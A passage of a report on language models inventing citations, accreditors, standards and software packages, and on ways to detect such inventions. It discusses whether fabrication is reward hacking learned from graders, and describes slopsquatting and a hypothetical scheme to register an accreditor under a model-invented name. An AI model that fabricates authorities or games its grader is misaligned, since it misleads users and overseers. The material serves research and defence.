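The finding on prestige is clearer. Khurana and colleagues sorted 480 journals and other outlets into four tiers of prestige and attached them to the invented citations. Error rates differed by at most 3.7 points between tiers, and no model's error rate rose or fell steadily with prestige. If graders behave the same way, an invented paper in *Nature* would score no higher than one in an obscure journal. Grader bias would then not explain why invented references so often credit eminent researchers. Models could instead be producing those names because they appear often in the training text.

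### Does training on grades increase fabrication?

If graders taught models to invent sources, fabrication should rise during the stage of training that uses grades. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for such a rise in two sizes of Tülu 3 and in OLMo 2, open models from the Allen Institute, which had released a version of each from every training stage. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure.

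The 900 questions covered American court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third were about well-known works, a third were about obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct source. For questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for the pretrained models to 56.7% for the finished models.

| Stage | How the model learns | Answers with a citation | Odds of fabrication, relative to the pretrained model |
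|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Predicts text | 5–21% | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitates example answers | 55–67% | 10.0 |
| Preference training | Learns from comparisons of answers | 76–84% | 17.1 |
| Final version | Mostly uses automatic checks | 76–84% | 17.0 |

Most of the increase came before the models had learned from any grades. The pretrained models also had a low rate of fabrication largely because they seldom cited anything. Learning to answer questions in the style of an assistant was enough to make them supply sources that they did not know. (Some example answers come from other models, though, and could pass on habits that those models learned from graders.)

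The odds then rose another 70% during preference training, in which Tülu 3 learned from GPT-4o's ratings. This is the best evidence for the last premise, but it has other possible explanations. Preference training can make answers longer and more responsive to requests, and either change could add citations even if the grader gave no credit for them.

Naboulsi also gave the same models different instructions. When asked for at least two citations, models trained beyond pretraining fabricated in 73.7% of their answers, up from 34.2% with no special instruction. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised the rate to about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. But a model that has learned to follow instructions will try to supply two citations when asked, whether or not a grader ever rewarded it for citing.

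Naboulsi predicted that if models fabricate because they are rewarded for it, the increase should be steepest for obscure but real sources, where the incentive to fabricate is strongest. It was not, either in the original twelve models or after he added three more. This weakens the case for reward hacking, although a general habit of citing could also produce an even increase across sources.

The exact rates are uncertain because a language model decided which disputed citations were fake. In a sample that Naboulsi alone checked by hand, about 22% of the citations that the process classed as fabricated were real, and it missed a similar share of the fabricated ones.

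Naboulsi tested whether a careless grader would favour the finished models by training a simple scoring program that used only the number and appearance of citations. The program scored the finished OLMo 2 higher than the pretrained version in 86% of pairs. This advantage almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations, so the program was mainly rewarding the number of citations.

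No developer is known to use such a program, and Skywork-Critic, an actual grading model, penalised extra citations. The two results are compatible because Naboulsi's program mostly compared answers with a citation to answers without one, whereas every answer Skywork-Critic graded had at least one. A grader could reward the first citation and still penalise the tenth. People behaved somewhat similarly in the chatbot experiment, where most of the extra trust came with the first citation.

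Other research makes it plausible that training on approval can encourage fabrication. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback became better at getting people to accept wrong answers, sometimes by making up supporting evidence. The study did not count invented institutions or references. Naboulsi also cites Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained a model on 80 tasks in which it could cheat and found that it misbehaved in unrelated settings too. A model that learns to invent sources when users ask for references could likewise start inventing them when users don't, but Qi and colleagues did not study citations.

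None of these studies changed the grader while keeping the rest of the training the same. Researchers could do this by training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with a grader that credits any source and the other with a grader that first checks whether the source exists. They could then count the authorities each copy invents. We know of no published experiment of this kind, so the last premise remains untested.

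## What carries over from accreditation fraud to language models

Checking a register can expose a fake accreditor, so it is natural to hope that it will also expose the institutions that language models invent. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. People judge an institution's standing by cues such as its name, a seal or a list of references.
2. Anyone can copy these cues at little cost.
3. A fake accreditor may look convincing on its own website, but a check against a register it does not control exposes it.
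4. Language models produce the same cues when they invent institutions.
5. A check against such a register should therefore expose their inventions too.

This is broadly right, but it ignores how hard it is to get into the register. That matters little for accreditors, which must pass a government review to get onto the Department of Education's list. But for some of the other things that models invent, anyone can add an entry to the relevant register in minutes.

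The claim about cues has reasonable support, though the evidence for accreditors is only indirect. Links raised people's trust in AI answers even when they were fake, and a list of references reassured historians reading about paediatrics.

### Colleges and journals built with AI

Copying was already easy, and generative AI has made it easier. Axact had more than 2,000 employees. Steve Morris, who runs a marketing company, told The Washington Times (2025) that scammers now publish more than 40 interlinked university sites in a weekend, and that some build networks of fake colleges and accreditors in less than an hour. The article gives no data to support these speeds, so they are only one businessman's estimate.

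CHEA's *Inside a Network of Fake College Websites* (2025) summarises an Inside Higher Ed investigation that found nearly 40 fake university sites, apparently made at least partly with AI, and fake accreditor sites that seemed to be connected to them. One of the fake universities, Southeastern Michigan University, imitated the website of Eastern Michigan University, a public institution, and offered a bachelor's degree for $31,680. Eastern Michigan complained, and the state's attorney general warned students about such sites in *Attorney General Nessel Issues New Consumer Alert on Fake College Websites* (Michigan Department of Attorney General, 2025). A paying customer of the fake university complained that its accreditors were also a scam. According to CHEA (2025), AI now helps to generate many fraudulent college and accreditor sites, and some fake accreditors imitate CHEA.

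Fake journals have changed in a similar way. Times Higher Education's *‘AI slop’ papers published under prominent academics’ names* (November 2026) described a group of little-known journals that put eminent researchers' names on AI-generated papers. Alan Said, a computer scientist in Gothenburg, discovered one when Google Scholar alerted him to a new paper under his name that he had not written. According to a Chinese account, 机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026), he complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address, and the company replied that the article was gone. But the journal had only replaced his name with somebody else's, and two days later it changed the name again. Said then found two more journals with the same editors. One had published dozens of papers under famous names, including Fei-Fei Li and Stuart Russell.

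Jamaluddin, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Journal indexation and predatory publishing*, argue that poor language and crude websites are no longer reliable signs of a predatory journal, because AI can write polished pages and policies. This is plausible, but their article is a narrative review and they did not measure the change. Repeating Shamseer and colleagues' 2017 count of spelling mistakes on predatory journals' homepages would show how much less reliable that sign has become. The fake universities' sites still had repetitive text and blurry backgrounds, but reporters may have noticed the sites because of those faults, so we can infer little from them about sites that nobody has noticed.

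Some of the replacement advice is no better. Axact had bought some .edu addresses, yet one expert told readers of The Washington Times that scammers cannot fake them. As a website's appearance reveals less, people have to rely more on the register.

### How a model differs from a fraudster

An institute that a language model invents should be easier to expose than a diploma mill's accreditor. To make money, fraudsters need customers to find them, so they keep one name, at least for a while, and build a website that shows up in searches. Someone who searches for the model's institute will usually find no website, telephone number or list of members.

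That advantage depends on the name being a one-off, and most invented names seem to be. The best evidence comes from software packages. In an earlier study of 16 models by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, 81% of the invented package names were each produced by only one model. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) also found that newer models tended to make isolated mistakes instead of repeating the same false name.

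A failed search is weaker evidence of fabrication for some claims than for others. If a model credits its advice to "best practice in supplier auditing", there is no list of best practices to check. Archives have a similar problem with documents that exist in a single copy. In Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia says it is much harder for her staff to prove that a unique record does not exist.

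Fraudsters also react to being caught. Ezell described Axact as still operating in 2020, five years after the newspaper investigation. Looking up a model's sources doesn't change the model, which will invent another source for the next reader. Its behavior changes only if developers train it differently or somebody gives it different instructions, and the change may not be the one they wanted. A model penalized for citing titles missing from an index might stop inventing titles, or it might learn to cite real papers that don't support its claims, which a catalogue search wouldn't detect.

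The contrast does not hold when a person uses a model to commit fraud. The people behind the fake universities had a motive to deceive and could produce text as quickly as a model.

### Requests for journals that do not exist

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs some heavily used research archives, has warned that chatbots send people looking for sources that don't exist, such as the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. The Library of Virginia told Vergano that ChatGPT generates an estimated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, though only some of those questions contain invented citations. The library expects to limit the time staff spend on verification.

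Checking works in many of these cases. Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds ‘preposterous number’ of fake references* (2026) describes how Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in Sheffield, tried to find two articles for a colleague. She opened the journal issues where they should have been and found different articles. The paper that cited them had appeared in a Springer Nature journal, and its author said she had submitted the references by mistake. The author sent Retraction Watch a replacement list that contained more nonexistent sources, and then another list that was genuine.

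A model takes seconds to produce a reference that a librarian may spend an hour checking. But Tay, a librarian, wrote in 2025 that ghost references no longer seemed a serious problem at his institution, and noted that most modern AI tools search the web first.

### Invented works that gather citations

An invented work can become easier to find over time, as happened even before language models. Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017) describes a made-up article with almost 400 citations. As Gizmodo explains, the publisher Elsevier invented it to show authors how to format a reference, and authors evidently left it in or copied it.

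In December 2025, Ben Williamson, who edits an academic journal, received a submission that cited him as the author of a 2021 article he had never written, "Education governance and datafication". Williamson traced the title through Google Scholar in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), and Digital Humanities Now's post of the same name (2026) describes a growing number of papers that treat it as a real source. A later analysis of the same reference, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, argues that such titles are predictable because models assemble them from real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Some authors may therefore have copied the title from earlier papers, while others may have got it from a model, and the number of citing papers does not show how many did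 each.

Either way, the work may get an entry in Google Scholar, which draws partly on reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing share of references that match no real publication already appear there as cited works. They accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so they would have missed any invented work that was cited often enough. This is another reason to think that their estimate of invented references is too low.

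Publishers rarely correct fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints containing unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the estimated fabricated references remained. An audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues identified 4,406 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of those papers by February.

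Fabricated papers can acquire official identifiers. For *The Ghost Couple* (2026), researchers from Samsung and the University of Warsaw traced the names that models habitually give to imaginary experts, above all Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Both appear as volcanologists on the team page of a real Spanish-language site about volcanoes. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports that the researchers also found 1,655 records by such authors on Zenodo, a research archive operated by the physics laboratory CERN. The records were attributed to journals that do not exist, and many had false publication dates. But each had a genuine DOI, the permanent code that identifies an academic work, so a reader who looked it up would find the paper. Anyone with a free Zenodo account can get a DOI.

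### Packages registered under invented names

Software developers download ready-made packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model recommends a package that does not exist, an attacker can upload malicious code under that name and wait for another developer to get the same recommendation. The developer's install command then downloads the attacker's code and can run it immediately. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack "slopsquatting".

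Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were invented. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five newer models the same questions and checked the package names against the live registries.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented package |
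|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the questions. DeepSeek, the open model, no longer stands out from the others. But none of the five did better than the best model in the earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, which invented 3.59% of its package references. Churilov did not test coding agents that can look up packages as they work, and such agents may do much better.

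The five models invented 2,282 different package names, including 104 that all five invented. Those 104 are under 5% of the names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or about 42%. Most invented names are rare, but a developer who encounters one has a good chance of encountering a common one, so attackers have good reason to pick those. About half of the 104 differ from a real package's name by a single character.

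Within about six months, people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%. One of the 25 contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers may have registered some to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

A list that included the 104 common names was accidentally public for most of that period. Others registered only one of those names, so publication made no visible difference. However, the comparison was too small to rule out a modest effect.

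Checking names against a registry can also make real things look invented. In earlier versions of the study, Churilov used package lists from 2025 and got rates roughly a quarter higher. Some of the names counted as invented belonged to packages that had been added to the registries since then. Many more were correct names that programmers use inside their code, which sometimes differ from the names in the registry.

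The opposite error, treating a name as legitimate because it exists, is more dangerous. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the package names flagged as hallucinations were already on PyPI, as poor imitations of well-known projects. Checking only whether a package existed would have let all of these through.

PyPI, npm, Zenodo and Google Scholar are registers in the sense that someone other than the claimant keeps them. But PyPI and npm do not review a newcomer's first upload, so an entry there shows only that somebody uploaded a file. If someone registered the package that MiniMax-M3 credited to Microsoft, a developer who looked it up would find it and might take that as confirmation. The third step of the analogy therefore needs the extra condition that a register shows standing only if its keeper examines claimants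 before admitting them.

### An accreditor under an invented name

Someone could try the same trick with an accreditor. They could ask several models who accredits online colleges in some obscure field, note any invented name that keeps coming up, buy a matching web address, and put up a site with a seal and a list of members. A student who got that name from a chatbot and searched for it would find the site.

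No documented case has come to light of someone adopting an institution's name because models had already invented it. University Business' *Zombie colleges roam the internet* reports that USA Today found a network of fictitious colleges whose accreditors also appeared to be fabricated, but nothing suggests that a model had invented those accreditors first. The nearest case involves a person's name rather than an institution's. Maiberg found that Research Gold, which sold supposedly human-made medical research, was entirely AI-generated and named an Elena Vasquez as its founder. Whoever built the site probably took the name from a model's output, which is different from choosing a name to catch people whom models send looking for it.

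Accreditors may be a less attractive target than packages. A malicious package can do damage as soon as a developer installs it, whereas a fake accreditor still has to persuade somebody to pay. A diploma mill can also name any accreditor on its own website, without needing a chatbot to recommend one. And nobody has measured whether different models invent the same accreditors, as they do with some packages. But searching for invented accreditors would cost little. Churilov estimates that a search for invented package names on the scale of the study costs about $1,160, and a search for accreditors could be much smaller.

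If somebody did try it, a web search would no longer expose the invention, but the Department of Education's list still would, because buying a web address does not get an agency recognised. CHEA advises students to confirm that either it or the Department recognises an accreditor, and that advice works equally well for a name from a chatbot. An invented medical society or management framework is harder to check because there may be no official list of real ones, so a convincing website could be enough to make it pass as real.

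## Detecting invented authorities

A person can usually find out in minutes whether an accreditor is genuine. Checking millions of names with software is harder, because the software will fail to find many genuine ones and nobody has time to investigate every name it fails to find.

### Matching references against databases

Zhao and colleagues faced this problem with 111 million references. Their software extracted the title from each one and looked for a close enough match in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It matched 95.1% of the references. The researchers read many of the unmatched ones and found that most were non-academic sources or had titles that the software had extracted badly. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, discard references that were probably not academic, which cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%. Extracting the titles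 again and repeating the search cut it to 1.54%. The software then searched for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

Even after this much cleaning, most unmatched references are probably genuine. Suppose that inventions make up 0.4% of references, about the estimate for arXiv in August 2025, and that the software flags the 1.54% it could not match before the Google Scholar search. In 10,000 references there would be 40 inventions and 154 flags. Even if the software caught every invention, the other 114 flags would be false alarms. In general:

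share of flags that are right = (share of references that are inventions × share of inventions flagged) ÷ share of references flagged

About 26% of the flagged references would therefore be invented (0.004 × 1 ÷ 0.0154). The software wrongly flags only 1.1% of genuine references, but there are so many genuine references that the false alarms outnumber the invented ones. The example is only illustrative, because the 1.54% covers all four archives and the Google Scholar search would clear some of the false alarms.

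The same software would be far more useful on references straight from a chatbot, where inventions are common. Both cases in the table are based on the assumption that the software catches every invented reference and wrongly flags 1.1% of genuine ones.

| Source of 10,000 references | Inventions | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on arXiv (0.4% invented) | 40 | 114 | 26% |
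| Models answering without search (17% invented) | 1,700 | 95 | 95% |

False alarms matter more when somebody's reputation depends on the result. The arXiv papers in the audit had about 30 references each, and if false alarms fell at random, a paper with 30 genuine references would have a 29% chance of at least one. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in papers that cite sources the databases cover poorly, such as niche or non-English journals, so the same authors would repeatedly come under suspicion.

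Relying on a single database can be much worse. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) requested records of real papers from the Zotero Translation Server, a free service that collects publishers' reference data. They received valid records for more than 95% of papers in materials science and quantum computing, but only 49.4% in medicine, although the medical papers came from journals such as *The Lancet*. They attribute the gap to paywalls. Anyone who treated a missing record as proof of invention would have rejected about half of the medical papers in the sample.

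They also found that giving a model web search does not make its references reliable. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and authors of 931 real papers and asked for full references. With search switched on, only 50.9% of the references were right in every detail. When ordinary software then fetched the official record and the model revised its answer, the figure rose to 78.3%. Most of the remaining errors would not count as fabricated authority, since the papers exist, but they make automatic matching harder.

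Tay tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit, which use code to verify each citation, and found that almost none were invented. The remaining faults were real papers cited for claims they do not support and small errors copied from the underlying index.

### Registers for other kinds of authority

References are among the easiest claims to check, because a title is specific and the databases are large. Other claims need other registers.

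| Claim | Where to look | What an entry confirms | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditor | The lists kept by the US Department of Education and CHEA | That one of them recognises the accreditor | Whether an unlisted body is fake, foreign or new |
| Research organisation | The Research Organization Registry (ROR) | That an organisation of that name exists and does or supports research | The quality of its work, and whether a small unlisted institute exists |
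| Technical standard | The issuer's own catalogue, such as ISO's | The number, title, edition and status | What the standard requires |
| Medical licence | The state board's licence search, or the General Medical Council's register in Britain | The holder's name and the licence's status | Whether the person using the licence is its holder |

The Research Organization Registry (ROR) is a free list of more than 100,000 organisations, each with a permanent identifier. Anyone can propose an addition, but curators review it first, so it is harder to get an invented institute listed than to put an invented package on PyPI. ROR does not assess the quality of the organisations it lists, and many professional societies and small think tanks may be missing.

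No known study measures error rates for automatic checks against these registers, but the rates should vary a great deal from one register to another. ISO catalogues its own standards, so a number missing from its catalogue is strong evidence of a mistake or an invention. But an institute may be missing from ROR simply because nobody has proposed adding it.

### Asking several models, or one model several times

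A model tends to repeat a real reference it has learned, but often gives a different answer next time if it is guessing. Naser tested whether this difference could filter out invented references without a database. The table shows how many of the titles matched a real work under his strict threshold.

| How often the title appeared | Share that matched |
|---|---|
| In answers from only one model | 16.5% |
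| In answers from two models | 87.4% |
| In answers from exactly three models | 91.8% |
| In answers from three or more models | 95.6% |
| In one of three attempts by the same model | 28.6% |
| In at least two of three attempts by the same model | 88.9% |

The improvement is large. A title that one model repeats is slightly more likely to match a real work than one that two models share. But the filter also discards real works, especially obscure ones that appear in only one model's output. At least a sixth of the titles from a single model were real, and probably more, because the strict threshold rejects many real papers with garbled details.

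Naser's figures may also overstate how well agreement between models identifies real papers. If he included the task in which models chose papers from a supplied list, some models agreed on real papers only because they were given the same list. Agreement between models from the same developer is also weaker evidence because they share training material. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had 54% of their combined titles in common, compared with 15% to 25% for most pairs.

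Models can also agree on something false. The five coding models that Churilov tested all invented the same 104 package names, and a rule that trusted any name given by three models would have accepted all of them. Models that have learned the same naming patterns can independently produce the same plausible name.

*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) describes a subtler test, borrowed from detectives who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. The researchers asked the model three times, in separate sessions, who wrote a paper, rather than whether the paper existed. The model then rated how much the lists of authors overlapped. For "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", one session produced Mark Braverman and three co-authors, while another produced Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai. Because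 the lists did not overlap, the title was probably invented.

The researchers tried this on 1,000 computer science titles from each of six models, using an exact search on Bing to decide which were real. They measured success by AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the method gives a random invented title a more suspicious score than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. AUC does not depend on how common inventions are, so a method with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when inventions are rare.

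With GPT-4, asking about a paper's authors had an AUC of 0.878. Asking ten times whether the paper existed did about equally well, at 0.887, and combining the two worked best. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the questions about authors worked better than the direct ones. Neither approach worked well on the smaller Llama models. These models are now old, and both approaches may work better or worse on newer ones.

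The method fails when a title suggests an obvious author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named as its authors Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The opposite error occurs when a model recognises a real title but cannot recall who wrote it.

Agrawal and colleagues tested only books and articles, but someone could question a model about an accreditor in the same way. Asking for its founding year or the name of its first president would leave more room for inconsistent answers than asking for its location. A model might always place an invented American accreditor in Washington because so many real ones are there.

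### Judging a reference by its text

Invented references also look slightly different from real ones. Naser trained a program on 27 features of the text alone, such as the length of the title, the number of authors and whether the reference contained "et al." The best version had an AUC of 0.876. When he trained it on references from nine models and tested it on those from a tenth, the average AUC fell to 0.834. It did best on references from GPT-4o-mini (0.916) and worst on those from Kimi K2.5 (0.672), so someone who used it on a model it wasn't trained on would not know how far to trust it.

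The clearest differences involved authors. Only 5% of the references that Naser classed as hallucinated contained "et al.", compared with 22% of the verified ones, and the hallucinated references listed fewer authors on average (1.81 against 2.07). The program's success may be partly circular, because Naser's match score took account of the authors and the year, so a real paper with badly listed authors was more likely to count as hallucinated. The program may have learned partly to recognise careless references.

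The program is still useful for deciding what to look up first, because it runs almost instantly and needs no database. Naser estimates that it could reduce lookups by 40% to 60%. It would be a poor basis for accusing anyone and would not work on accreditors or standards, which have no list of authors.

### Reading the model's internal activity

The familiarity signals that Ferrando and colleagues found inside Gemma 2 suggest another approach, which is to watch the model while it writes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, asked several open models for long answers full of specific details, including references and legal cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each name, date and citation and marked whether it found support. The researchers used these labels to train a probe, a small formula that reads the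 model's internal activity at each token:

probability of invention = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is a list of numbers describing the activity in one late layer of the network. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. A name's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. The model already computes *h*, so the probe adds almost no computation and can flag a name as it appears.

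The table shows results for Llama 3.3-70B. The last column gives the share of invented items each method caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine ones.

| Method | AUC | Inventions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the meanings of repeated answers | 0.71 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with small trained additions to the model | 0.90 | 72% |

The best probe is clearly better than comparing repeated answers, but not accurate enough to rely on. In an answer with 100 names, 10 of them invented, it would catch about seven and wrongly flag about nine of the 90 genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues say it is not ready for high-stakes use.

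The labels are also unreliable. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with Claude on 84%. In a separate test, the researchers inserted errors into Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged items. Since the same process labelled the test answers, the probe's true accuracy could be somewhat higher or lower than reported in the table.

For institutions, it may matter more that the researchers counted an item as hallucinated if Claude found too little information to decide. A small, genuine accreditor with little online presence could be labelled this way, so a probe trained on these labels may partly learn to flag obscurity.

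Probes are also weak at detecting false connections between real things. The chatbot character Emilie claimed a degree from Imperial College London and registration with the British medical regulator. Both institutions exist, so there is no invented name to flag, but the claimed degree and registration were false.

An outsider cannot read the internal activity of a commercial model such as ChatGPT, but can feed its answer to an open model and run the probe on the open model's activity. When Obeso and colleagues tested probes on text from other models, the AUC usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.04 from the AUC on text from the probe's own model. The probes performed worse on text from larger models, possibly because a small model lacks some of the facts that a larger one gets right.

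They also tried stopping the model whenever the probe's score crossed a threshold and having it say "I don't know" instead. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, Llama 3.3-70B normally answered about 80% of questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it early raised that proportion, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

### Lists of approved and suspect journals

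People who deal with predatory journals have relied on lists of titles to avoid and lists of titles that have passed a review. The first kind has a poor record. *Predatory publishing lists* (Kakamad, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten of them and found that six gave no criteria for including a journal and only one clearly explained how a journal could get off it. Four drew mainly on Beall's list, so a journal's presence on several lists is not independent confirmation that it is predatory. The lists ranged from 24 to 29,020 journals. According to the review, Kscien's list is the only one updated daily and the only one that uses sting operations, but some of the reviewers belong to the organisation that runs it.

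Checks for questionable journals can give very different results depending on the list used. *Identifying publications in questionable journals in the context of performance-based research funding* describes yearly checks of a Flemish database of research publications. For 2006 to 2015, Beall's lists flagged 185 journals and 501 publications. For 2007 to 2016, the checkers instead used a commercial list from Cabells, which flagged 65 journals and 91 publications. The two periods share nine of their ten years, so most of the drop must come from the change of list.

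*Predatory Journals*, a guide from Canada's Centre for Journalology, advises against using Beall's lists. It suggests checking whether an open access journal is listed in the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) and belongs to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), both of which screen journals. Both require a journal to have operated for a year, so an honest journal newer than that will fail both checks.

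Many established journals would also fail a check against the DOAJ. Only 9.3% of the 418 African open access journals examined in *Discoverability of African Journals by Google Scholar and Inclusion in Scopus* appeared there, so a university that accepted only DOAJ journals would reject about nine in ten of them. About 74% of all the journals in the study, open access or not, were on the ISSN portal, but an ISSN is not evidence of peer review, and accepting any journal that has one would let in most predatory journals.

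Lists of approved institutions are much more useful for detecting invented ones than lists of suspect institutions, because most names that models invent appear only once. A list of known inventions would help only with the few that recur, such as common false package names or the imaginary expert Elena Vasquez.

### Screening journals with software

Software can assess a journal that is on neither kind of list. *An open automation system for predatory journal detection* (Chen, Su et al., 2023) compared the text of 833 predatory and 1,213 legitimate journal websites and found that words such as "international", "impact", "index" and "peer" were more common on the predatory ones. It trained eight kinds of classifier on 80% of the sites and tested them on the rest. The best classifier caught 98.2% of the predatory sites with few false alarms.

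That result probably overstates the system's accuracy on new sites, because Chen and colleagues tried many vocabulary sizes and reported the one that did best on the test sites. They also took their examples of predatory journals from Beall's list and a similar one, so the system learned to reproduce those lists' judgments, including any mistakes. The system relies on the words on a publisher's homepage, which the publisher could change in an afternoon.

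Zhuang, Liang and Acuna (2025), in *Estimating the predictability of questionable open-access journals*, attempted the harder task of screening journals that nobody had yet classified. They trained their system on 12,869 journals that the DOAJ had approved and 2,536 that it had removed for breaking its rules, according to Particle.news' *AI Screens Open-Access Journals, Flags 1,000+ as Questionable in Science Advances Study*. The system could use website features as well as signs that are harder to disguise. Physics World reports that dubious journals published unusually many articles, by authors who listed many affiliations and often cited themselves.

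The table shows the estimated results for 15,191 journals, using the error counts that Particle.news gives.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Questionable journals | 1,092 | 1,782 |
| Acceptable journals | 345 | 11,972 |

About 76% of the system's flags were correct, a much higher share than in the example with arXiv references. The share was higher because about one journal in five was questionable, even though the system wrongly flagged 2.8% of acceptable journals, more than twice the error rate in that example. It missed about 62% of the questionable journals, which was its main weakness. Enssib, the French national library school, explains that users can adjust the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the system then misses even more questionable journals.

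The tool misses most questionable journals, so it makes more sense as a way to choose which journals a person should examine first than as a "firewall for science", as Acuña called it in a CU Boulder announcement (2025). The Scientist's *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time* discloses that Acuña founded a company that sells research-integrity tools.

### What moderators and editors miss

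Archives and journals already check manuscripts, though not mainly for invented references. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references were about 4.5 times as common in 30,981 manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators as in accepted papers. The moderators were evidently rejecting poor work that often contained such references. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv passed moderation.

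Journals did no better, publishing 85.3% of the invented references in the preprints that reached them. The journals with the most influential papers had the fewest invented references and those with the least influential had the most, but rates in between showed no clear trend.

These figures cover checks in place up to August 2025. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. CERN Courier reports that arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers and also accepts complaints from readers. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

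The number of papers gives them good reason for doubt. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and nearly 9,000 support tickets. arXiv responded by limiting how many papers each person can submit. If those submissions had about 30 references each, a matching program with the error rates in the earlier example would raise about 14,000 false alarms that month and correctly flag fewer than 5,000 references. Requiring strong evidence protects innocent authors from being penalized because a search failed, but somebody still has to investigate the flags.

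### Checking an invented standard

Suppose a hospital reads in a language model's output that ISO/IEC 42987:2024, "Independent audit of conversational systems", requires a yearly audit of its chatbot. The standard is fictitious, but the reference is correctly formatted and the hospital's compliance officer has no reason to suspect it.

Naser's text classifier would be little help because a standard has no authors to count. The officer could ask the same model three times which standard covers chatbot audits. Different numbers would be a strong warning that the model is inventing them, but a consistent number would prove little about whether the standard exists.

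She could also ask the model for the title in several new sessions, giving it only the number. Conflicting titles would suggest that the standard was invented. Asking which committee wrote the standard would be less informative if she mentioned its subject, because one joint ISO and IEC committee is responsible for most of their AI standards and the model could name it without knowing this one. If the hospital ran its own open model, a probe might flag the digits, though nobody appears to have tested probes on standards.

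The officer should search ISO's catalogue first, which is quicker than any of this, and save the repeated questions for authorities that have no catalogue, such as a named auditing framework. The catalogue includes withdrawn standards and drafts as well as current editions, so if 42987 is missing, the model probably either got a digit wrong or invented the standard. The officer would then look for a real standard that the model could have misquoted. ISO/IEC 42001:2023 covers management systems for AI, but its number, year and title all differ from those the model gave, so it is fairer to call the reference invented.

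## Training models not to invent authorities

Looking up every authority a model names takes time, and most readers won't do it. Developers would rather have a model that invents fewer authorities, and the most direct way to get one is to train it on examples of answering "I don't know".

### Teaching a model to abstain

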